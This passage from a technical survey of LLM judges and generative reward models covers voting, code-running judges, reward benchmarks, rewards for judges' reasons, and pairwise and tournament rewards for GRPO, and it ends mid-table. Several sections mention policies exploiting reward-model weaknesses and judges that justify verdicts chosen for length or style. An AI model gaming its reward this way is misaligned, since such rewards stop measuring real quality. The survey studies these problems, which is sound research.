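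Voting helped least on PPE Correctness. If the judge had a 60% chance of being right on every pair, independently each time, a majority vote over 32 verdicts would be right about 87% of the time, with ties broken at random. The actual figure is 60.4%. The judge must therefore be right nearly every time on some pairs and wrong nearly every time on others, where voting can't correct it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that voting works because each new judgment brings new criteria, so the total reflects more points of view. Their ablation gives this little support, because voting seems to help almost as much when the judge writes no criteria. Without criteria, voting over 8 judgments scored 68.0%, a gain of 0.5 points over greedy decoding, compared with a gain of 0.7 points with criteria.

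The benefit of repeated sampling also depends on the type of judge. Liu and colleagues built a semi-scalar judge based on the design of Ankner and colleagues. Taking 8 samples raised its average only from 68.5% to 68.8%, because its score hardly changed from sample to sample, even when the critique did.

ReVeR gained much more. Before Liu and Wang trained its rubric writer with reinforcement learning, averaging five scores per answer raised its accuracy from 68.1% to 73.5%, above the 71.7% that its teacher reached with a single judgment. Part of the gain may come from how they measure accuracy, since they treat ties and invalid judgments as errors and averaging removes most ties.

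### Filtering the votes

Some judgments are bad, and adding them to the total makes the verdict worse. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the "meta RM", to predict whether a judgment is correct. This scalar model reads the prompt, the answers, and DeepSeek-GRM's criteria and critique. They trained it on both right and wrong judgments, which they had already checked against the label. For each case, the meta RM rates all the judgments, and only the higher-rated half count toward the total.

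DeepSeek-GRM judged the two number-sequence programs three times, scoring the correct and faulty programs (8, 8), (9, 5) and (10, 7), for totals of 27 and 20. The meta RM rated the tied judgment −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. Keeping only the two highest-rated judgments excludes the careless tied one and gives totals of 19 and 12, so the correct program still wins.

With 32 judgments, the filter raised the average from 71.0% to 72.8%, a larger gain than that from replacing greedy decoding with 32 unfiltered judgments. Much of its effect on PPE Correctness came from IFEval, one of the five parts, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.4%. Accuracy on the other four, which cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, rose by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. On the code pairs, the judge stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

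The filter also gives the verdict some of the strengths and weaknesses of a scalar model. When Liu and colleagues kept only the best-rated of 32 judgments, the meta RM effectively determined the verdict. Accuracy rose to 65.2% on PPE Correctness but fell to 65.2% on RMB, well below ordinary voting. DeepSeek's own Bradley–Terry model shows the same pattern more strongly, with 66.7% on PPE Correctness and 57.9% on RMB. Keeping half of the judgments avoids most of the loss on RMB and retains some of the gain on PPE Correctness.

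Liu and colleagues also argue that repeated judgments can be a better use of computation than a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 unfiltered judgments from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5%, while one judgment from the 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. But the larger version had only supervised training, on 50,000 sampled judgments, so this comparison underestimates what a larger judge could do. Running the 32 judgments in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

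### Judges that run code

DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE Correctness rises from 59.8% to 91.6% when it gets the correct answer along with the question. So the main obstacle on these tasks is finding out what is correct, which neither better criteria nor more votes can do directly. The gain is smallest on IFEval, where the judge still reaches only 75.9%. Liu and colleagues examined a sample of the judge's errors, which included failures at counting and matching patterns in text, both of which a short program can do reliably.

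Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge to write Python programs as part of its judgment. The judge reasons, writes a program, reads the output and continues, with up to three programs before the verdict. The rule for its reinforcement learning combines three conditions:

reward = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × F × T)

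C is 1 if the verdict matches the label, F is 1 if the format is correct, and T is 1 if all programs run without errors and the judge stays within the limit of three. Otherwise each is 0. A correct verdict after a program that crashes therefore gets a reward of 0.1, and a wrong verdict gets 0 however good the code is. On safety prompts and general requests, F is 1 only if the judge runs no program. Running one reduces the reward for a correct verdict to 0.1, which also teaches the judge when to use code.

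Xu and colleagues started one version of TIR-Judge from 10,000 example judgments by Gemini-2.5-Flash, which could run code. Another version had no teacher and alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own successful judgments. At 4 billion parameters, the version without a teacher scored 1.2% higher than the one with a teacher. On seven benchmarks, TIR-Judge outperformed strong reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs.

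ReVeR lets the judge decide for each criterion whether to run a program. Its rubrics separate hard rules, which an answer either satisfies or doesn't, from principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. Each satisfied rule adds one point to the total. The principles together add less than one point, so they only affect the ranking of answers that satisfy the same number of rules.

One prompt asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Answer A contains 16 and answer B contains 13. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and gave A 3.10 and B 2.00. Rubric-ARM, which compares two answers by reading them, had nearly the same rule in its rubric but chose B in all six runs. With the answers in one order, it wrote that only B satisfied the rule. With the order reversed, it wrote that both failed but B came closer.

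Liu and Wang compare many judges on pairs of this kind. IFEval and IFBench consist of instructions with checkable requirements, and RewardBench Chat covers ordinary conversation.

| Judge | Runs code | IFEval pairs | IFBench pairs | RewardBench Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, distilled, 32 billion | No | 63.2% | 58.6% | 95.3% |
| Rubric-ARM, 8 billion | No | 70.8% | 65.9% | 89.4% |
| TIR-Judge, 8 billion | Yes | 83.0% | 68.4% | 78.3% |
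| ReVeR's base model, untrained, 4 billion | Yes | 70.7% | 61.9% | 75.3% |
| ReVeR, 4 billion | Yes | 83.3% | 75.9% | 85.4% |

The trained judges that run code are the best at checkable instructions, ahead of even a judge eight times the size of ReVeR. On ordinary conversation, where there is little to count, they do worse than the other trained judges. Access to code alone is not enough, since ReVeR's base model could also run programs and did no better on IFEval than Rubric-ARM. The trained judges also differ in their base models, rubrics and training data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the code.

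Running code also makes judgments longer and adds a new source of errors. The example judgments that ReVeR learned from have a median length of about 3,100 tokens per answer, not counting the rubric. In those examples, 29% of the programs crashed or ran out of time. The teacher could run only one program per judgment, so it could not repair a failed one, but ReVeR can run up to three.

A program can check only what can be computed from the text of the answer. A judge would need search to check facts about the world. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving prompted judges web search and code produced consistent gains, though their size depended on the task. In one of its failures, DeepSeek-GRM compared two replies to a user who had complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. The responding model admitted in the first reply that it had no access to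 current prices, and listed new prices in the second. DeepSeek-GRM gave the accuracy of the prices a weight of 30% and rated the second reply well on it, although it could not look up any prices.

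## How accurate are trained judges, and do they decide for the right reasons?

Most of the scores in the last three sections measure static accuracy, which is a judge's agreement with labels on a fixed set of answers. These tests take little compute because they don't involve training a policy on the verdicts. The results depend heavily on where the answers and labels come from.

### What the benchmarks contain

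A label records either which answer people prefer or which answer is correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark with both kinds of label. PPE Preference uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. For PPE Correctness, a model answered each question 32 times, a program checked the answers, and the researchers drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, and the wrong ones contain mistakes it actually made, much as in reinforcement learning. RewardBench is less realistic in this respect, because some of its worse answers are artificial, such as buggy versions of correct programs.

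*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. As a prompted judge, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on the resulting pairs. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may be especially hard for GPT-4o because it wrote them. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guesses afresh each time therefore scores 25%, while one that guesses once and sticks to its guess scores 50%.

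*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can pick the one right answer out of four. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users, so a judge is less likely to have seen them in training. Reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because each right answer is set against three wrong ones instead of one. A judge that prefers the right answer to any single wrong one 90% of the time would pick it out of four only 73% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent.

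| Benchmark | Contents | Basis of the labels | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning | Earlier data sets, with manual checks | 50% |
| RM-Bench | Pairs on chat, mathematics, code and safety, with misleading differences in style | Correctness | 50% |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs from 20 models, in over 121 languages | Votes by 6,120 people | 50% |
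| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts on knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instructions | Programs | 50% |
| RMB | Real users' prompts on several skills, some with more than two answers | Preferences of people or a model | 50% for pairs |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | Known answers and program tests | 25–50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus and ties | Programs, other models and manual checks | 25%, except for ties |

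(In the "ties" domain, several answers are equally good, such as "red" and "green" for a color of the rainbow. The judge should score them all above the wrong answers, without large differences among them.)

Some of these sets are small. JudgeBench has only 42 pairs on code, so a single pair changes that score by 2.4 points.

### Scalar and generative models in 2026

Two papers with the same first author introduce new judges and compare them with older ones. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents RightDiff. The table shows some of their results.

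| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 (27 billion parameters) | Scalar | 93.8% | 67.3% | 80.6% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | Scalar | 90.4% | 67.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 86.7% | 72.5% | 79.6% |
| J1 (8 billion) | Trained judge | 85.7% | 73.4% | 79.6% |
| JudgeLRM (8 billion) | Trained judge | 82.2% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| STEP-GRM (8 billion) | Trained judge | 87.2% | 75.7% | 81.5% |
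| RightDiff (8 billion) | Trained judge | 86.1% | 76.1% | 81.1% |

The scalar models score higher on RewardBench, but the trained judges score higher on RM-Bench, where an attractive style can hide a wrong answer. PaTaRM reports the same pattern in its comparison with Bradley–Terry models.

The table's scalar models and GPT-4o all date from 2024, so it does not show that generative judges have overtaken scalar models. A newer scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, has the highest score in *RewardBench 2* at 84.1%, ahead of every generative judge there, but neither of the 2026 papers includes it. The RightDiff paper claims a new best score of 82.6% on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, but it also leaves out the older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, which reaches 91.4%.

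### What an average hides

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek made a more controlled comparison by training several kinds of reward model from Gemma-2-27B, using the same data wherever the design allowed.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (Bradley–Terry) | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Scalar, compares pairs | 87.1% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
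| Semi-scalar | 82.0% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

The averages differ by at most 1.3 points. However, the Bradley–Terry model is 6.9 points ahead of DeepSeek-GRM on PPE Correctness and 11.1 points behind it on RMB. A developer training a policy on mathematics should choose differently from one training on general requests, but neither could tell this from the averages. Liu and colleagues conclude that scalar models are more biased toward particular domains. The range of scores supports this, but the Bradley–Terry model also predicts people's votes in PPE Preference better than DeepSeek-GRM does.

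Generative judges can beat scalar models on tasks with checkable answers. On the mathematics questions in *RewardBench 2*, Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted judge scored 89.8%, compared with 77.6% for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2. On the "focus" questions, where the wrong answers are slightly off topic, Gemini scored 80.5% and Skywork scored 98.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong reasoning model and can probably solve many of the mathematics problems itself. DeepSeek-GRM started from a much weaker model, so its low score on PPE Correctness may reflect that model's limited ability to solve the problems rather than a general weakness of written judgments.

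### Does static accuracy predict a better policy?

Frick and colleagues tested this with training runs. Nine reward models, all scalar, each scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers turned each model's scores into preference pairs and used them to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies, without knowing which was which.

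The best policy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for Llama before this training. On the usual scale for such ratings, it would win about 55% of direct comparisons with the original. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained using Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored about 94% on RewardBench.

Among these nine models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy on the pairs in PPE Preference was the best predictor of the policies' ratings, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluation and those ratings. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 chatbots behind the answers barely predicted the ratings, presumably because training depends on individual comparisons. The evaluation's correlation with the ratings rose to 0.80 when they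 gave more weight to each model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, even if the reward model is good on average.

With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. The correlation is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers looked at many combinations of metrics and domains. They chose popular models with high RewardBench scores, so there was little variation in those scores to predict from. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers by the original model, so the experiment could not show how well a reward model scores the new kinds of answers a policy starts to write during reinforcement learning.

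Malik and colleagues added this missing case by training one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on *RewardBench 2* raised the policy's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to roughly the same level, about the 60.3 that DPO reaches on similar data. The benchmark could therefore identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any decline later in training.

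Some reward models that scored high on the benchmark hardly helped the policy. These had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

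Static accuracy is a much better guide to Best-of-N selection. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from the same Tulu model, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that its scores rise with Best-of-N gains on code and mathematics. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model judges answers much like those in a benchmark.

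In the 2026 results, too, the model with the higher benchmark accuracy produced policies with a lower win rate. ArmoRM averaged 79.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 76.3% for RubricRM, a generative judge. But when Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared policies trained by DPO on each model's preferences, the average win rate was 42.2% with ArmoRM and 47.1% with RubricRM.

Accuracy may be the wrong quantity to measure. It is popular because it needs only preference labels, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects that it treats every disagreement with the true reward as harmful. Suppose, as an invented example, that four answers have true rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. Their GRPO advantages are 1.09, 0.12, 0.12 and −1.33, so the two mediocre answers also become slightly more likely. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answers a reward of 0, the advantages are 1.5, −0.5,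 −0.5 and −0.5, and only the best answer becomes more likely. Swapping the rewards of the best and worst answers would also count as an error, but it would make the worst answer more likely and the best less likely.

Better benchmarks might close part of the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of particular users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with Best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. Most of the evidence so far comes from scalar models, but a later section describes an experiment in which generative judges with similar static scores produced very different policies.

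### A correct verdict for a bad reason

Static accuracy also ignores the judge's reasons. Suppose a user wants to know how many minutes there are in a week, and gets two answers:

- **Answer A:** A week has 7 days of 24 hours, and each hour has 60 minutes, so there are 10,080 minutes.
- **Answer B:** 10,800.

In one judgment, the judge multiplies 7 by 24 by 60, finds that B is wrong, and chooses A. In another, it praises A's detail and friendly tone without checking the numbers, and chooses A. A rule that checks only the verdict rewards both judgments equally, although the second way of judging would pick the wrong answer if the correct one were short and the wrong one long.

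A judge with habits like these can score well on a benchmark. Frick and colleagues included a simple baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers the longer answer. It was right on only 31% of PPE's code pairs. A judge that always chose the shorter program would therefore be right on about 69% of them without reading any code, and would beat all but one of the 15 other models in that comparison.

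A judge's written assessment can make a habitual preference look reasoned. For example, a judge may prefer response A because it is longer, then list accuracy, clarity and brevity as criteria and say that A wins on all three, even though response B is obviously shorter. Three projects from 2026 try to prevent this by basing the reward on more than the verdict.

### Checking each criterion

STEP-GRM writes a rubric for the pair, decides for each criterion whether A wins, B wins or they tie, and then gives a final verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues check the decisions on the individual criteria with a second model, the probe. The probe sees the prompt, the two answers and a single criterion. It doesn't see the rest of the rubric or the judge's verdict, so it can't simply agree with the overall winner. The reward for a judgment is

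reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) + (share of criteria on which judge and probe agree) + 0.2 × (format reward)

In the example, the judge preferred A on all three criteria. If the probe favors B on brevity and A on the other two, that judgment earns 1 + 0.67 + 0.2 = 1.87 if it is well-formed. A well-formed judgment that correctly favors B on brevity and still chooses A overall earns 2.2.

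The probe checks whether a decision on a criterion is right, but not whether the criterion matters. If the judge's only criterion is detail, the probe will agree that A is more detailed. A second training signal therefore covers the choice of criteria. After the judge has written its assessment, the same model rereads it with a reference rubric added to its instructions. Each token then gets a weight:

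weight = sigmoid(5 × log(probability with the rubric / probability without it))

A token's weight is 0.88 if the reference rubric raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.12 if the rubric lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2. Training therefore gives the most weight to the parts of the assessment that the rubric supports. The reference rubrics seem to come from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the large language model that annotated the training pairs, so this method passes on a stronger model's criteria. The finished judge uses neither the probe nor the reference rubrics.

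Training the 4-billion-parameter probe on single criteria made it more useful than an untrained probe with 32 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter version of STEP-GRM averaged 79.7% on RewardBench and RM-Bench with the trained probe and 78.9% with the larger, untrained one. It averaged 78.3% when training rewarded only the verdict.

### Rewarding the differences that matter

RightDiff first lists the differences between the two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, applies them and gives a verdict. In the example, the different totals are material, while A's length and tone are immaterial because the user did not ask for either.

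A teacher model wrote the example judgments for supervised fine-tuning in separate steps. It wrote the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the answers, which made it harder to tailor the criteria to a particular answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues then discarded judgments with a wrong verdict or with quotations that did not appear in the answers. The material differences and criteria in the remaining judgments became the reference evidence for reinforcement learning.

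During reinforcement learning, another model compares the judge's claims with this evidence and gives each match a score from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (sum of the match scores / number of reference items)

Suppose there are two reference items and the judge lists five claims. The first claim matches an item with a score of 0.9, and the second is about length and matches nothing. Only the first two claims count, so a correct verdict earns 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. Each claim can match only one item, which stops the judge from covering several items with one vague remark. Without the limit on the number of claims, the judge learned to list 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. Unlike a verdict-only reward, this reward can also distinguish between judgments when every verdict in a group is correct.

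Both papers evaluate their judges on pairs from HelpSteer3, where people had explained their preferences, and compare the judges' reasons with those explanations.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on the verdict | With the additional rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **STEP-GRM:** correct verdicts | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| Match between the judge's criteria and people's | 30.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% |
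| Correct decisions on the matching criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |
| **RightDiff:** correct verdicts | 74.5% | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| Share of people's main reasons that the judge found | 68.3% | 54.1% | 79.6% |
| Correct verdicts without matching evidence | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

Ordinary rule-based reinforcement learning made the verdicts slightly more accurate but the reasons worse. In RightDiff, the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence doubled. The additional rewards improved both verdicts and reasons, but STEP-GRM still gets about a third of its decisions on matching criteria wrong.

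The two papers' results are not independent, because both papers draw on the same pool of about 109,000 training pairs and use Qwen models to turn people's explanations into reference evidence. RightDiff's training rewards almost exactly what its test measures, so a large improvement on that test is less surprising. A judge's failure to match the reference evidence is not always a mistake, since the judge can give a good reason that nobody wrote down.

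It is also unclear how much accuracy judges lose on other tests when they stop deciding for good reasons. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone lowered RightDiff's score on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%, as we would expect if the judge had learned to rely on style. In the STEP-GRM experiments, the same kind of training raised the score from 72.1% to 73.2%.

Both teams also used their judges to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO. The average win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.8% with STEP-GRM and 48.7% with RightDiff, compared with 47.1% for the best of the other reward models. Neither team trained a policy with the verdict-only version of its own judge, so we can't tell whether better reasons produced the gain. Chen, Huang and colleagues say that RightDiff resists length bias. But on AlpacaEval, correcting for length reduced the win rate of its policy by 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 points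 for the policy trained with a Skywork scalar model. After the correction, RightDiff's policy was one point ahead of the Skywork policy.

### Criteria that work for another model

Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, test a judge's rubric by giving it to a second model. The judge, Proxy-GRM, compares two answers to a question about an image. During reinforcement learning, the second model receives the question, the image, both answers and the rubric, then chooses the better answer. The judge gains 1 point if its own verdict is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. It gains or loses another point depending on whether the second model chooses correctly, and gets 0.5 for the right format.

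| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal Reward Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second model | 72.2% | 85.3% | 82.9% |
| Second model trained by supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Second model also trained by reinforcement learning | 73.4% | 84.8% | 81.8% |

The extra reward clearly helped on only one of the three benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues also gave Proxy-GRM's rubrics to three other models. These rubrics raised the models' accuracy by 0.4 to 4.3 points (1.8 on average) compared with rubrics from a judge trained without the extra reward. Most of the benefit came from ordinary reinforcement learning. On VL-RewardBench, for example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was right 43.3% of the time with its own rubrics, 66.4% with those of the judge trained without the extra reward, and 66.8% with Proxy-GRM's.

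The second model was more useful before its own reinforcement learning than after. Qiu and colleagues found the same difference between two versions of another reward model, Unified-Reward. They argue that reinforcement learning on verdicts teaches a model to reach the right answer without following the rubric faithfully, which makes it a worse test of the rubric. This evidence comes from a different group and fits the results for STEP-GRM and RightDiff, but it is indirect because nobody measured how faithfully the models followed the rubrics.

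The projects got different results on how best to combine the rewards. RightDiff averaged 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench when a wrong verdict canceled all credit for good evidence, and 79.6% when the researchers added the two rewards. Qiu and colleagues found that simple addition worked better than all seven schemes they tried that made the reward for the verdict depend on the second model's choice. The difference may come from what the extra reward measures. RightDiff's judge can list plausible evidence and still choose the wrong answer, whereas Proxy-GRM's extra reward already depends on the second model reaching the correct verdict.

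That dependence is also Proxy-GRM's main weakness as a test of reasons. The judge writes its rubric after seeing both answers, so it can include criteria that merely identify the answer it prefers. In the example about minutes, a rubric based on detail and friendliness would lead the second model to choose A. The judge would then earn full marks even though neither model had checked the multiplication.

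## How does a verdict become a reward for another model?

After training a judge, developers usually freeze its weights and use it to grade another model, the policy, during reinforcement learning. In each step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge grades them, and GRPO turns the grades into advantages. Only the score or choice enters this calculation, so even if the judge explained at length what was wrong with an answer, the policy learns only that the answer did worse than others in its group.

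### Expected scores

The Meta and Yale researchers trained their policies on about 117,000 instructions that they had not used to train the judges. For each instruction, the policy writes eight answers, and a pointwise judge scores each from 0 to 9. Many answers would tie if the rewards were whole numbers, so Liu, Yu and colleagues use the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.

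The table follows four answers through one update, with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Judge's probabilities | Most likely score | Its advantage | Expected score | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on 7, 40% on 8 | 7 | −0.50 | 7.4 | 0.48 |
| B | 10% on 6, 90% on 7 | 7 | −0.50 | 6.9 | −1.13 |
| C | 40% on 7, 60% on 8 | 8 | 1.50 | 7.6 | 1.13 |
| D | 90% on 7, 10% on 8 | 7 | −0.50 | 7.1 | −0.48 |

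A's expected score is nearly as high as C's, but with whole-number scores the update lowers A's probability as much as that of B, the weakest answer. With expected scores, A becomes more likely and B gets the largest negative advantage. If C's most likely score had also been 7, all the whole-number scores would have been equal and the policy would have learned nothing from this prompt.

The decimals in an expected score can be real information or noise, depending on the judge. GRPO ignores the overall size of the differences between scores, so even a few hundredths of a point of noise can change the policy. Taking the expected score removes only the randomness in sampling the final number. If the judge reasons first, its reasoning is also sampled, and another attempt could lead to a different score. After arguing for a 7, the judge may also put nearly all of its probability on 7, which leaves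 the expected score hardly finer than a whole number.

### Win rates

A pairwise judge produces no scores, so Liu, Yu and colleagues compare every answer with all the others in its group and use its win rate as the reward:

reward = number of comparisons won / (number of answers − 1)

Suppose A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Then A wins all three of its comparisons and each of the others wins one, so the rewards are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The mean is 1/2 and the sample standard deviation is 1/3, which gives A an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5 each. The cycle among B, C and D does little harm here, because those three answers tie.

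Win rates also limit the effect of a single wrong verdict. In a group of eight, each answer is compared with the seven others, so one mistake raises one answer's reward by 1/7 and lowers another's by the same amount. With a pointwise judge, one bad judgment determines an answer's whole reward. Part of the advantage of win rates may therefore come from having more judgments per answer, and a pointwise judge could get a similar benefit by scoring each answer several times.

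The average reward in a group is always one half, because every comparison has exactly one winner. (The Meta and Yale paper gives the average as zero, which is correct only after GRPO has subtracted the mean.) The training reward therefore stays flat whether the policy is getting better or worse. The average score from a pointwise judge, by contrast, at least shows whether the judge is rating the answers higher than before. To track progress, Liu, Yu and colleagues regularly compared the policy's answers with those of a fixed outside model, GPT-4o.

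### What judging costs

Grading can take as much computation as training the policy, because the judge has to assess every answer the policy writes. In the Meta and Yale experiments, the policy's answers can be up to 2,048 tokens long and the judge's output up to 4,096. The policy and the reasoning judge each used four machines, with eight GPUs per machine. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them on the judge's machines.

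A pairwise judge made training take about six times as long, so 1,200 steps would take about a month on the same hardware. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the judge has to read two answers each time instead of one.

The gap widens with group size, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. *DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64 answers, or 2,016 pairs per group.

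### Tournaments

A knockout tournament ranks a group with fewer comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a policy that searches the web and writes long answers to research questions. In the simplest form, a judge compares eight answers in four random pairs, then the four winners in two pairs, then the last two in a final, for a total of seven judgments. An answer gets one point for every win, so the champion gets three points, the other finalist two, the losing semifinalists one each, and the other four none.

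The result depends partly on the draw. The second-best of eight answers has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting no points, like the worst answer. In the example with the cycle, A wins the tournament under any draw, but the runner-up depends on which answer A meets first. If A meets B first, C beats D and reaches the final. A then gets 2 points, C gets 1, and B and D get 0. C's advantage is 0.26, while B and D each have an advantage of −0.78, although the judge's verdicts are no reason to prefer C to the other two.

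Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the tournament with new random pairs, add up the points, and rescale the totals so that the best answer in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the four answers in the example go through each of the three possible draws once, B, C and D end up equal again.

The judge in these experiments was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted rather than trained to judge. For each question, it used a rubric of five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written before training. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows its scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks, after one and two passes through the training data. The same judge graded these tests, except in the last column, where Qwen3-30B-A3B graded the policies after one pass.

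| Reward | Judgments per question | Training time, first pass | Score, first pass | Score, second pass | First pass, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (average of five methods) | 8 or more | 11.5 hours | 39.0 | 39.8 | 29.3 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 | 50.2 | 38.6 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
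| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 | 38.7 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 | 43.1 |

Here, comparing answers seems to work better than scoring them, even with a similar number of judgments. Two of the pointwise methods gave each answer one overall score, which takes eight judgments per question, and reached 38.6 and 36.0 after the first pass, compared with 42.4 for a single tournament. But none of the pointwise methods used expected scores, so the judge may have produced more ties than necessary.

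It is less clear that tournaments are better than comparing all pairs. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge picks two winners from groups of four. The 4.52-point improvement in the paper's abstract is the difference between the best of ten tournament settings after the second pass and the single run with all pairs. The ten settings averaged 51.8, only 1.2 points above that run, and four scored below it. One pointwise method, GDPO, which combines separate scores for the criteria, reached 50.7, slightly above the all-pairs run.

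It is hard to say how many tournaments are best, because most settings had only one training run and the scores vary a lot. Three tournaments gave the best result in the table after the first pass, but the worst of the four tournament settings after the second.

The other judge's scores are stronger evidence for tournaments. All four tournament settings in the table scored higher than comparing all pairs and every pointwise method. But the order within each group differed considerably between the two judges. The pointwise method that did best under the training judge, at 42.8, came last under the other judge, at 24.2, so some of its improvement was probably specific to the training judge. On a second test, HealthBench-Professional, the differences were much smaller. The tournament settings scored between 51.1 and 52.5, compared with 51.7 for all pairs and 48.2 to 50.6 for the pointwise methods.

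The number of judgments is also a poor guide to training time. A single tournament needs fewer judgments than any pointwise method but took five times as long as the pointwise average. Three of the five pointwise methods scored each criterion separately, which requires 40 to 56 judgments for eight answers. Tournament rounds have to run one after another, which adds some delay, but comparing all pairs has no rounds and took the longest. The policies may also have differed in how long their answers were or how often they searched the web. Each additional tournament added only three to five hours.

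### One random opponent

An even simpler method compares each answer with one other answer from its group. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train policies for creative writing, from greetings and slogans to long stories. The policy writes six texts for each request. The judge compares each text with one of the other five, chosen at random, and the text gets a reward of 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. This takes 6 judgments, while comparing every pair would take 15.

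If the judge's verdicts put the six texts in a consistent order, the second-best text wins against four of its five possible opponents. Its average reward over all draws is 1.2, but one time in five it is compared with the best text and gets −2, the same as the worst text. The average rewards from best to worst are 2, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2 and −2, which are the win rates on a different scale. On average, the policy therefore gets the same information as from comparing all pairs, but each update is noisier.

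| Method | Judgments for 8 answers | Judgments for 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 8 | 64 |
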